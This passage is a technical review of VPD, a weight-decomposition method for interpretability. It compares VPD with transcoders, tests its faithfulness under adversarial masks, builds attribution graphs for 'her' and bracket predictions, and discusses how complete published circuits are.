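After 20 steps the predictions are clearly worse, though the generated text isn't complete nonsense. By 160 steps the divergence reaches 25. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. For the divergence to be as high as 25, the masked model has to give very low probability to tokens that the original model predicts. Removing all 24 matrices results in a divergence of 67.2.

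The decomposition fails VPD's own definition of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that no combination of these masks change the output. The adversary had to use the same settings on all 128 texts in the batch, so damage on this scale points to systematic flaws rather than noise on single texts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better search during training would make the decomposition more robust.

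The adversarial training still helped. In a control run without it, the loss was much higher when the masks removed most of each unimportant subcomponent. So the evidence supports the relative claim that VPD is more faithful than the same method with random masks only. It also suggests that damaging combinations are rare, since random masks raise the loss by only 0.13. Someone who removes subcomponents for an ordinary reason may never encounter a damaging combination, but no test has measured how often they would.

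Full robustness may not be achievable. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B, and tried training without the ablation losses or without the loss that ties the subcomponents to the original weights. The subcomponents became easier to interpret, though slightly less diverse. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation losses could make weights easier to edit. But they doubt whether it is possible in practice to get components that can be removed in any combination, and whether such components would have other benefits.

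### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The parts aren't directly comparable, so they counted them in three ways:

- **Active parts per module.** This is the number of active features in a transcoder layer, or of important subcomponents in a weight matrix.
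- **Active parts per MLP output.** With 16 active parts per module, VPD uses 32 for each MLP, because an MLP has two matrices. A CLT uses 64 for the fourth MLP, because features from all four layers write to it.
- **Active parameters.** A VPD subcomponent in an MLP has 3,840 numbers. A PLT feature has 1,536, and a CLT feature in the first layer has 3,840 because it has four decoder vectors.

VPD had the smallest increase in loss under all three counts. However, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output. The transcoders were also trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's settings imply about 13 billion, so training the transcoders for longer might have narrowed the gap.

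In a second comparison, the transcoders also trained on the final predictions. This requires a choice about what each transcoder receives as its input. It can be the original model's residual stream or the altered stream, which contains the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs both ways and tested each version both ways. The increases in loss were:

| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
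|---|---|---|
| PLT trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLT trained on altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

In this comparison, PLTs do as well as VPD or better when the test matches their training. The PLT with an increase of 0.18 had 32 active features per layer, but the best PLT with 16 still had an increase of only 0.23. But PLTs do much worse when the inputs change, and CLTs show the same pattern. A transcoder that reproduced what its MLP does should work with either kind of input. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors, which plausibly explains such a large drop.

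PLTs trained one layer at a time were less fragile. Replacing a single MLP with one of these PLTs raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four MLPs raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. VPD is steadier, probably because it is trained on many partly masked versions of the model. It is unclear why its loss increase of 0.32 to 0.42 is larger than the 0.23 increase from removing unimportant subcomponents in all 24 matrices.

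These comparisons measure predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about internal steps. VPD also provides some direct evidence. With random masks, it reproduces the model's intermediate activations with a mean squared error of 0.41, although its training loss does not reward this. Adding a term that rewards it lowered the error only to 0.33. But Cao and colleagues found that a similar term noticeably improved VPD on the larger models.

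### Do the subcomponents have recognizable roles?

Many subcomponents respond to an obvious category. One in the second layer's attention responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". To compare whole dictionaries, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. A language model is given a set of texts that activate a subcomponent, plus one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder is easy to spot only when the other texts have something in common, such as conjunctions.

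VPD scored much worse when any importance above zero counted as active than when the importance had to exceed 0.1. With the higher threshold, it scored about as well as PLTs and CLTs trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this threshold by noting that ignoring importances below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, which is a good argument that the weak activations matter little. But they appear to have varied the threshold only for VPD, and transcoders might also score better without their weakest activations.

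Intruder detection only tests whether the texts have something in common. It doesn't test whether anyone has correctly described what they share or knows how the subcomponent affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents, based on up to 30 examples each. The labels omitted, for instance, that two query subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text, whatever those tokens are.

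Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* gives some evidence about effects. It compared ten ways of grouping subcomponents into larger components. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time scored 0.99 for matching the mechanisms, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Mayner then split the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model into 1,024 groups. Given "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model should continue with "her". Removing the groups selected for this behaviour made "her" more than a million times less likely. Turning on only those groups restored 99.9% of the difference in log-probability between a model with everything off and one with everything on.

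So importance values help find subcomponents that work together. But removing the groups found this way disrupted unrelated text more than removing groups found by the two main alternative methods, so they aren't cleanly limited to one behaviour. Mayner used the published decomposition unchanged, so the study doesn't replicate VPD's main results. The study also appeared on the website of the company that developed VPD.

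### Room for more subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD suffers from feature splitting, as transcoders do, by running it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different definition of "in use".) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, when the dictionaries of PLTs and CLTs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

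They then checked how often a part of a small dictionary had more than one match in a larger one, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. Of the features in the smaller PLT, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger PLT. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

The constant number of active subcomponents is the stronger result, because the number should have grown if VPD were splitting mechanisms whenever it had room. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in toy networks and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories. The 2.7% is hard to interpret because separate VPD runs don't resemble each other much, and a subcomponent with no match can't be counted as having two matches.

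SPD, the earlier method, showed something like splitting when the importance penalty was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this mostly to a technical flaw that allowed masks to fall below zero, and the effect largely disappeared once they fixed the flaw.

### Agreement between random seeds

If VPD finds the parts that a model is really made of, two runs that start from different random numbers should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions and did the same for each kind of transcoder. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and took its cosine similarity, then averaged the results:

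| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| PLT trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLT trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| PLT trained in the usual way | 0.81 |
| CLT trained in the usual way | 0.61 |

Before training, VPD's read and write directions score about 0.13, so the runs do find some of the same structure. The score for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both directions match at 0.5, for example, the subcomponents match at only 0.25. The score for whole subcomponents before training is 0.01.

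VPD is about as consistent between runs as transcoders with a similar training objective, but much less consistent than ordinary ones. Consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method can make the same mistake every time, but inconsistency is a more serious problem for the claim that VPD has found the model's own mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a neural network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of subcomponents is one valid description among several, and details that differ between runs shouldn't count as discoveries about the model. But nobody has shown that the different runs are equally faithful, and it might be that none of them is faithful enough.

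### Changing what a subcomponent writes

Components made of weights should also make a model easier to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". A rule based on tokens alone wouldn't work, because colons and semicolons have many other uses. In the third layer's MLP, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one of them and replaced its write direction $u$:

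$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right) v^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of the token "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs a minus sign because $v^\top x$ is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. If $v^\top x$ is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent adds a vector of length 6 in the "o" direction.

The edit worked, so they compared its side effects with those of LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRAs for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples, with a penalty for changing other predictions. Then they measured how much each edited model differed from the original on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset where the subcomponent isn't important.

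| Compared with | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | LoRA | Hand edit |
| LoRA with 947 examples | LoRA | LoRA |

The hand edit won only one of the four comparisons, and Goodfire's summary of the paper acknowledges the gap. But it was the first technique that Bushnaq and colleagues tried, and it needed no training beyond the decomposition. One layer comes after the edited one, and a write direction that avoids disturbing that layer might have fewer side effects. However, they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, and they call the example "cherry picked". It shows that an edit based on a subcomponent's apparent role can work, but it doesn't establish how often such edits would work.

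A later experiment on the same decomposition gave a better result. One of the paper's researchers trained a single number, the multiplier on a subcomponent whose label mentions only German. Training on about four tokens of German text was enough to reduce the model's German predictions to chance while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRAs needed 32 tokens. The change damaged Italian but left French and Spanish almost intact, although nothing in the training protected them.

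The researcher acknowledged that the comparison favors VPD, because the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text. A reader on the forum asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have done the same. The researcher had not tested one, but replied that an autoencoder has no obvious equivalent of this edit because its directions aren't parts of the weights. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage comes from decomposing weights and how much from already knowing where the model handles German.

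## Building an attribution graph with weight components as nodes

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a small language model that predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To make this prediction, the model has to recognize that a possessive pronoun is likely, keep track of the princess, and connect princesses with female pronouns. To trace these steps, they built an attribution graph whose nodes are subcomponents of the model's weight matrices. The nodes come from the attention matrices (query, key, value and output) as well as the MLP matrices, so the graph can show why the model attended to "princess" and what information it moved from there.

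### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for each subcomponent at each token position where its causal importance is above zero, as well as nodes for the prompt tokens and the predicted token. It has no error nodes, because VPD gives the remainder of each matrix an importance of zero. Without error nodes, the graph is simpler than a transcoder graph, but it doesn't show how much it leaves out.

The activation of subcomponent $c$ is $a_c = v_c^\top x$, where $x$ is the input to its matrix at that position. Unlike the activation of a transcoder feature, it can be negative. The edge from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

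$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

The product of the first two factors is the usual gradient-times-activation estimate of the source's contribution. Multiplying by the causal importance $g_{c'}$ removes sources that aren't needed to compute the model's output. If the derivative is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the importance is 1, the edge is 2. If the importance is 0 instead, the edge is 0 even though the source is active.

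The asterisk means that the calculation stops gradients at all other subcomponents, so the edge measures only the direct effect. Suppose raising the source by 1 raises the target by 0.2 directly and by 0.3 through a third subcomponent. The ordinary derivative is 0.5, but the derivative in the formula is 0.2. The indirect effect appears in the graph as a path through the third subcomponent. A direct edge can still skip several layers through the residual stream.

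Most edges connect nodes at the same token position. The exceptions run from key and value subcomponents to output subcomponents in the same attention layer, and their source can be at the target's position or any earlier one. In a transcoder graph, one edge may combine a huge number of routes through heads in different layers. In a weight-component graph, each movement of information between tokens has its own nodes, such as a value subcomponent at "princess" and an output subcomponent at "lost".

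### Local estimates instead of exact sums

The edges into a transcoder feature add up exactly to its input because the method freezes attention patterns and normalization. Bushnaq and colleagues don't freeze attention, so some of their edges pass through strong nonlinearities and are only estimates.

The accuracy of an edge estimate depends on what lies between the two nodes. Edges into query, key and value matrices, and into the first matrix of an MLP, cross only a normalization step, so they are nearly linear. An edge from a value subcomponent to an output subcomponent is linear for a given attention pattern. But edges from queries and keys pass through the softmax, and edges from the first matrix of an MLP to the second pass through the MLP's neurons, both of which are nonlinear.

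Such edges don't have to sum to the value being attributed. For example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 contribute 6 to the attention score. The gradient method attributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the query and 2 × 3 = 6 to the key, for a total of 12. Each number makes sense separately, because removing either the query or the key would remove the whole 6, but they aren't shares of the score.

Gradients are especially misleading when a softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and gives 99% of its attention to the first, whose score is 4.6 higher. If a subcomponent contributes 6 to that score, the gradient implies that removing it would lower the first token's attention weight by about 0.06. Removing it would actually put the first token's score 1.4 below the second's and lower its attention weight from 0.99 to about 0.20. A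 subcomponent that is essential to where a head attends can therefore have a weak edge in the graph.

### Adding up edges over a dataset

An edge describes one prompt. To find subcomponents that interact regularly, Bushnaq and colleagues add up the edges between each pair over all texts and all valid pairs of positions, then normalize:

$$\hat{A}(c' \to c) = \frac{\sum_{b,t_1,t_2} \text{attr}_{b,t_1,t_2}(c' \to c)}{\left(\sum_{b,t} g_{b,t,c'}\right)\,\mathrm{RMS}(a_c)}$$

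Here $b$ is the text, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the positions of the source and the target, and RMS is the root mean square of the target's activation over all tokens. Suppose a source has an importance of 1 at three tokens and 0 elsewhere, with edges of 2, 4 and 6 to a target whose RMS is 8. The edges sum to 12, which is an average of 4 over the three tokens, and dividing by the RMS gives a normalized value of 0.5.

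Positive and negative edges can cancel in this sum. If a source changes the target's activation from 5 to 8 in one text and from −5 to −8 in another, the edges are 3 and −3. A variant therefore measures the effect on the activation's absolute value, which makes both edges 3. Neither version accounts for the target's importance, so the total can include effects from texts where the target is unimportant.

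### Pruning for a single prediction

The model needs about 205 subcomponents at a typical token, so a graph for "The princess lost" would have around 600 nodes. Many of them matter only for other predictions, such as what follows "The". To find those involved in predicting "her", Bushnaq and colleagues learn a new set of causal importances for this one prompt. They start from the original importances and leave the weights and subcomponents unchanged. Only subcomponents that had an importance above zero can stay in the graph. The loss is

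$$L_{\text{post-hoc}} = \lambda_{\text{recon}}\left(L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda_{\min} L_{\text{imp}}, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = -\ln p_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x, t^*)$$

where $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the probability that the masked model gives to the chosen token $y$ at position $t^*$. $L_{\text{recon}}$ uses random masks, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the same quantity under the worst masks that an adversary finds, and $L_{\text{imp}}$ is the usual penalty on importance. For the princess prompt, $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.09. The subcomponents that keep an importance above zero become the nodes.

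Weight components are pruned before the edges are computed, and each pruning step tests whether the masked model still makes the prediction. Pruning a transcoder graph instead ranks nodes by their influence along the edges and never runs the model without the discarded nodes.

VPD's main training keeps the adversary from exploiting random noise by making it reuse its masks on other texts. This isn't possible with only one prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary choose masks only for subcomponents that were important on the original prompt. They assign random masks to the rest.

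For comparison, they also prune with plain masks, which equal the importances, so anything with an importance of zero is always off. This simpler method might seem good enough, because the subcomponents are fixed and the optimization can no longer create false ones.

Both methods reward a high probability for "her", even if it doesn't match the original model's. The loss is 0.53 at the model's probability of 0.586 and falls to 0 at a probability of 1, so pruned graphs tend to give "her" a higher probability than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative loss, the KL divergence from the model's full prediction, which would remove this bias.

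### The princess and the prince

Pruning with an adversary left 150 nodes for "her". Pruning with plain masks left only six. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested each graph under all three kinds of mask, and did the same for the adversarially pruned graph that predicts "his" after "The prince lost":

| Graph | Original model | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 150 nodes | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
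| "her", 6 nodes | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", 160 nodes | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The 150-node graph is fairly robust to attack, though the drop to 0.443 shows that it is incomplete. Its strongest edge into "her" comes from a subcomponent of the fourth layer's attention output matrix, at the position of "lost". Removing this subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction to "his". The subcomponent's strongest inputs are two subcomponents at the position of "princess", one in the key matrix and one in the value matrix. The value subcomponent's strongest input comes from the first layer's MLP, which reads the token "princess" directly.

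This path seems to carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost". The key subcomponent and the query subcomponent it works with are both important on almost every token, and together they make the model attend to the previous token. So the information reaches "lost" because "princess" is the previous word, and the attention doesn't appear to depend on "princess" being a female noun. One step is less clear, because a subcomponent in the first layer's MLP responds to female names and text about women but also to unrelated text, some of it scientific.

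The next strongest edge into "her" comes from the third layer's MLP and traces back to "lost". A subcomponent on this path uses context to detect verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", but only 2.9 on the second "like", where its importance is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues think the path promotes object pronouns after a verb. That description can't be quite right, since "her" is possessive in this sentence and the path also appears in the graph for "his", where the object pronoun would be "him".

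The six-node graph consists almost exactly of the strongest nodes on these two paths, four leading from "princess" and two from "lost". With everything else off, these nodes give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, but the prediction also depends on the rest of the model. It disappears under adversarial masks because the six nodes can't suppress other parts of the model that promote different words. Pruning with random masks didn't solve the problem. It left 14 nodes, and the adversary again pushed the probability below 0.0005.

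The six nodes also include no query or key subcomponents. With all of these switched off, every attention score is zero (unless the model has bias terms), so "lost" attends equally to "The", "princess" and itself. In the original model, particular query and key subcomponents direct attention to "princess". The small graph therefore reaches the right answer without a step the original model uses.

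Still, fewer than 150 nodes may truly be involved. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably have some role, because the optimization would otherwise have removed them. But some may only serve to withstand noise that the adversary exploits on this one prompt. Graph size also depends on the penalty. The six-node graph used a $\lambda_{\min}$ of 1.0, about 11 times the value for the larger graph, so the difference in size doesn't measure the adversary's effect alone.

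The prince prompt gives another reason to distrust the small graphs. Of the 150 nodes in the large princess graph, 95 also appear at the same positions in the large prince graph. These include the path that starts at the verb but, as expected, not the path that carries femaleness. The six-node graph for "his" also has one path from the noun and one from the verb, but it shares no subcomponents with the six-node graph for "her". Someone who saw only the small graphs might think the model uses separate mechanisms for these nearly identical sentences.

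The noun path in the small prince graph responds to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that "his" may be the default unless something contradicts it. To support this, they ran the princess prompt with only the six prince nodes, and the model predicted "his". This is weak evidence, because the optimization selected these nodes for producing "his" and left out the ones that carry femaleness. The earlier ablation is better evidence, since removing one subcomponent from the otherwise intact model changed the prediction from "her" to "his".

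### Closing a bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547, which requires information about the bracket opened three tokens earlier. Pruning with an adversary leaves 158 nodes, most of which seem to be involved in predicting closing brackets and similar symbols. The two strongest edges into ">" come from MLP subcomponents in the fourth and third layers. Removing the fourth-layer subcomponent from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the third-layer one lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then gives more probability to symbols such as ")", so it still has information that something needs closing, but no longer has information about which bracket was opened.

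Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention in three layers. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model, one layer at a time:

| Attention layer | What the query and key subcomponents respond to | Probability of ">" after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Nearby tokens in general, and formatting boundaries | 0.015 |
| Third | Opening brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols | 0.02 |
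| Fourth | Nearby tokens in general | 0.498 |

The third layer's result is the most informative. Without that layer's output, the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so the layer seems to supply the type of bracket. Removing the second layer's output does broader damage, since the top prediction becomes the end of the document. In the fourth layer, the researchers left one subcomponent in place because removing it ruins the prediction. They think this subcomponent mainly keeps later activations at their usual size.

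The second and third layers also work in series. One of the third layer's queries at "v" gets strong input from a second-layer subcomponent that is active in markup and code, and weak input from another that is active while an angle bracket is open. This query matches keys on opening symbols. A graph with frozen attention patterns couldn't show this, because the second layer affects where the third layer attends.

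The graph also led to a successful prediction. None of the queries seemed to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might already predict ">" after "u". It does, with a probability of 0.119, which makes ">" the most likely token. After the comma, it doesn't predict a closing bracket, presumably because a comma means more is coming.

Pruning with plain masks leaves 14 nodes, which predict ">" correctly but fail completely under attack. The penalty here was only twice as strong as for the 158-node graph, so the difference in penalty is less likely to explain most of the difference in size. The path that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the 14-node graph goes from the opening bracket through the third layer's attention to the MLPs, and does not involve the second layer's attention.

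The large graph shows why plain masks can miss that layer. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents from the graph lowers the probability of ">" to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1.000 under plain masks. An ordinary ablation of the original model lowers it to 0.015, which is the best evidence for using an adversary because it agrees with the adversarial result and contradicts the plain one.

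### Circuits that are sufficient but incomplete

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects any study that finds a circuit by masking without an adversary, which would include much of the research on circuits. Most such studies replace everything outside the circuit in one fixed way, such as with zeros or averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists replacement with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss, which is almost the opposite of what an adversary would choose.

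Other circuits also outperform the model they came from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 attention heads. When the other heads' outputs are replaced by values from different prompts, the correct label leads by a margin of 0.89 on one kind of task, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set of heads. The circuit is clearly important, but the gap of 0.34 between it and the intact model means that heads outside it also affect the answer, so a complete account would have to include the parts that work against the correct label.

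Outperforming the model doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, though. The 150-node princess graph also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 under plain masks, partly because the loss rewards overconfidence. It differs from the six-node graph in how it behaves when other parts of the model are on.

Researchers knew before VPD that matching the model's output isn't enough. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small comes within 13% of the full model's logit difference (a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56), but Wang and colleagues also wanted it to be complete, because backup heads can take over when the main ones fail. The test for completeness is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and check that the effects are similar. The bracket graph fails this test under plain masks, since removing the second layer's attention output barely affects the graph but drastically affects the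 model. Removing parts can therefore detect such a problem without an adversary, provided someone thinks to remove the right ones.

One could object that adversarial masks are too artificial to matter. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found large failures with ordinary inputs. They took three published circuits and replaced the activity outside each one with values from randomly chosen prompts for the same task. Over a million pairs of prompts, the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the circuit's was as follows:

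| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next parameter in a Python docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect object circuit did worst when someone gave a "kiss" or a "necklace", perhaps because other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for later years was more reliable, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer matched the model's. The test is harsher than the ones used to find these circuits, where the two prompts in a pair were more alike, but it didn't require any unusual masks.

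Changing the type of ablation can also make a circuit fail. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studied circuits that complete docstrings when the edges outside the circuit carry values from a corrupted prompt. When those edges carried average values instead, the accuracy of a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B fell to zero, while a circuit of the same size in the 1B model still scored 0.92. A circuit with few edges may therefore be unable to do the task alone.

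A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the underlying problem easy to see. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six nodes with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The pairs cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Node $v_1$ alone gives the right output on every input, and so do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together. These two circuits share no nodes, so reproducing the output can't establish which one the network uses. It uses both, along with $v_3$ and $v_5$. If the omitted nodes could be on or off in any combination, as in VPD, only a circuit containing the first five nodes would always give the right output, because switching any of them changes the output on some input.

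Hadad and colleagues propose a requirement that is stricter than plain masks but looser than VPD's adversary. A circuit must match the model, within some tolerance, for every set of values that the rest of the model could take over a continuous range of inputs. This excludes combinations of values that no input in the range could produce. Their method proves that a circuit meets the requirement instead of searching for counterexamples. They tested it only on vision models, where circuits found by sampling failed under tiny perturbations.

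Pruning a transcoder graph doesn't create quite the same problem, because it never switches the weak nodes off, but the result still depends on the researcher's choices. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned transcoder graphs at many settings and kept only the edges that survived every time. The resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least once. Repeating VPD's pruning with different penalties could similarly show which of the 150 nodes are stable. But the stable nodes might not be a complete explanation, since the strongest nodes would survive at every setting even if weaker ones also mattered.

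A small sufficient circuit can still be useful. The six princess nodes identify the strongest influences in favour of "her", and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895 under plain masks but only 0.275 under random ones. Someone who wanted to change the model's choice of pronoun could reasonably start with them. However, they are a poor basis for claiming that nothing else affects the choice, and safety arguments often need such a claim. The larger graph is better evidence for it but doesn't yet explain much. Bushnaq and colleagues traced its two strongest paths and didn't try to interpret the rest.

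### From attribution graphs to computational graphs

An attribution graph shows only how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, so even a complete and fully labelled one wouldn't explain how the model computes its answer. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which specifies how to calculate each node from earlier ones and could therefore produce the output without the original model.

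For example, one neuron might compute ReLU($a + b - 1$) and another $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the gradient method gives each input an edge of 1 to both neurons. Removing $a$ would reduce the output of the ReLU neuron from 1 to 0 and the output of the other from 2 to 1. The ReLU neuron needs both inputs, but the edges don't show this.

A transcoder graph is closer to a computational graph than VPD's graph is, because its edges are enough to calculate each feature's activation, though only in the rewritten model. VPD's graph describes the original model's weights, but less precisely.

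The MLPs would be the hardest part of the model to turn into a computational graph. Each subcomponent of an MLP's second matrix depends on many neurons, and each neuron may respond to a combination of many subcomponents of the first matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that these combinations are fairly simple. If a model uses the same MLP for facts about the Eiffel Tower and for arithmetic with months, training should discourage the two from interacting, because they would interfere with each other.

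They measured this roughly by checking whether two subcomponents of the first matrix write to the same neurons at the same tokens:

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{c,i}|\,|u_{c',i}|}{\sum_i u_{c,i}^2} \;\cdot\; \frac{\sum_{b,t} |g_c a_c|\,|g_{c'} a_{c'}|}{\sum_{b,t} (g_c a_c)^2}$$

Here $u_{c,i}$ is the weight with which subcomponent $c$ writes to neuron $i$, and the importances $g$ and activations $a$ are those at token $t$ of text $b$. Suppose $c$ writes with a weight of 1 to two neurons, and $c'$ writes with a weight of 1 to only one of them. Suppose also that $c$ has an activation of 2 at four tokens, $c'$ has an activation of 2 at only one of those, and both are fully important whenever they are active. Then $I_{c,c'}$ is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, but $I_{c',c}$ is 1, because $c$ is involved every time $c'$ acts on a neuron, while $c'$ is involved in only one of the eight cases where $c$ does.

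In the first layer's MLP, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that VPD's grouping method had already put in the same component, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer's MLP had many more large values, which may mean that VPD decomposed this layer badly. The measure also doesn't account for whether an interaction affects the model's output, so Bushnaq and colleagues consider these results encouraging but far from conclusive.

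## Weight components in larger pretrained models

The VPD graphs for "her" and ">" come from a 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for their own research. Other researchers have decomposed the weights of widely used models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen 3 8B. So far they have either covered only a small part of each model or dropped some of VPD's requirements.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

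*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD, the predecessor of VPD, to transformers. SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance from that subcomponent's own input, which is a problem for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for the output, but SPD would have to give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the importance at one token can depend on other tokens.

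The first test was on a toy network with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input is a string of random tokens in which a special token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first special token, which takes two steps. In the first layer, that token attends to the special token and records that it came before. In the second layer, the special token at the end attends to the recorded token and copies it. SPD recovered both steps, with a single subcomponent in five of the six query, key and value matrices. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which is too much for one direction.

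The decomposed network's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns were not (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). This may be harmless, since the training loss covered only the last prediction, which most tokens in the first layer don't affect.

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, the decomposition can use the unneeded subcomponents to build a shorter circuit of its own. To discourage this, they masked only some of the matrices at a time, as VPD later did. They ended up with 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only for Kobe Bryant (on "obe" and "Bryant") and one only for "Woods".

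They then edited the original model. If $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are a subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W' = W - \left(\hat u^\top W\, \hat v\right)\hat u\,\hat v^\top$$

This removes everything the matrix writes along $\hat u$ in response to $\hat v$, whichever subcomponents it came from. The correct sport became much less likely, and the model's predictions on unrelated sentences changed little. When prompted instead for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods".

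The edit shows that these directions matter for the two facts. It is weaker evidence that the first MLP stores those facts, because earlier research, as Christensen and Smith point out, found that one can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it. The 96 subcomponents also explain two sentences at most. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody had tested an SPD decomposition under adversarial masks. Such masks severely damaged their own decomposition when they trained it on random masks alone.

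### One code for features and weights

VPD selects how to split a matrix mainly by the split's effect on the model's final prediction. In a deep model, this training signal has to pass back through every later layer. ASPD, proposed by Cao and colleagues, instead relies on the matrix's own output and uses activation features to determine which weight components are on.

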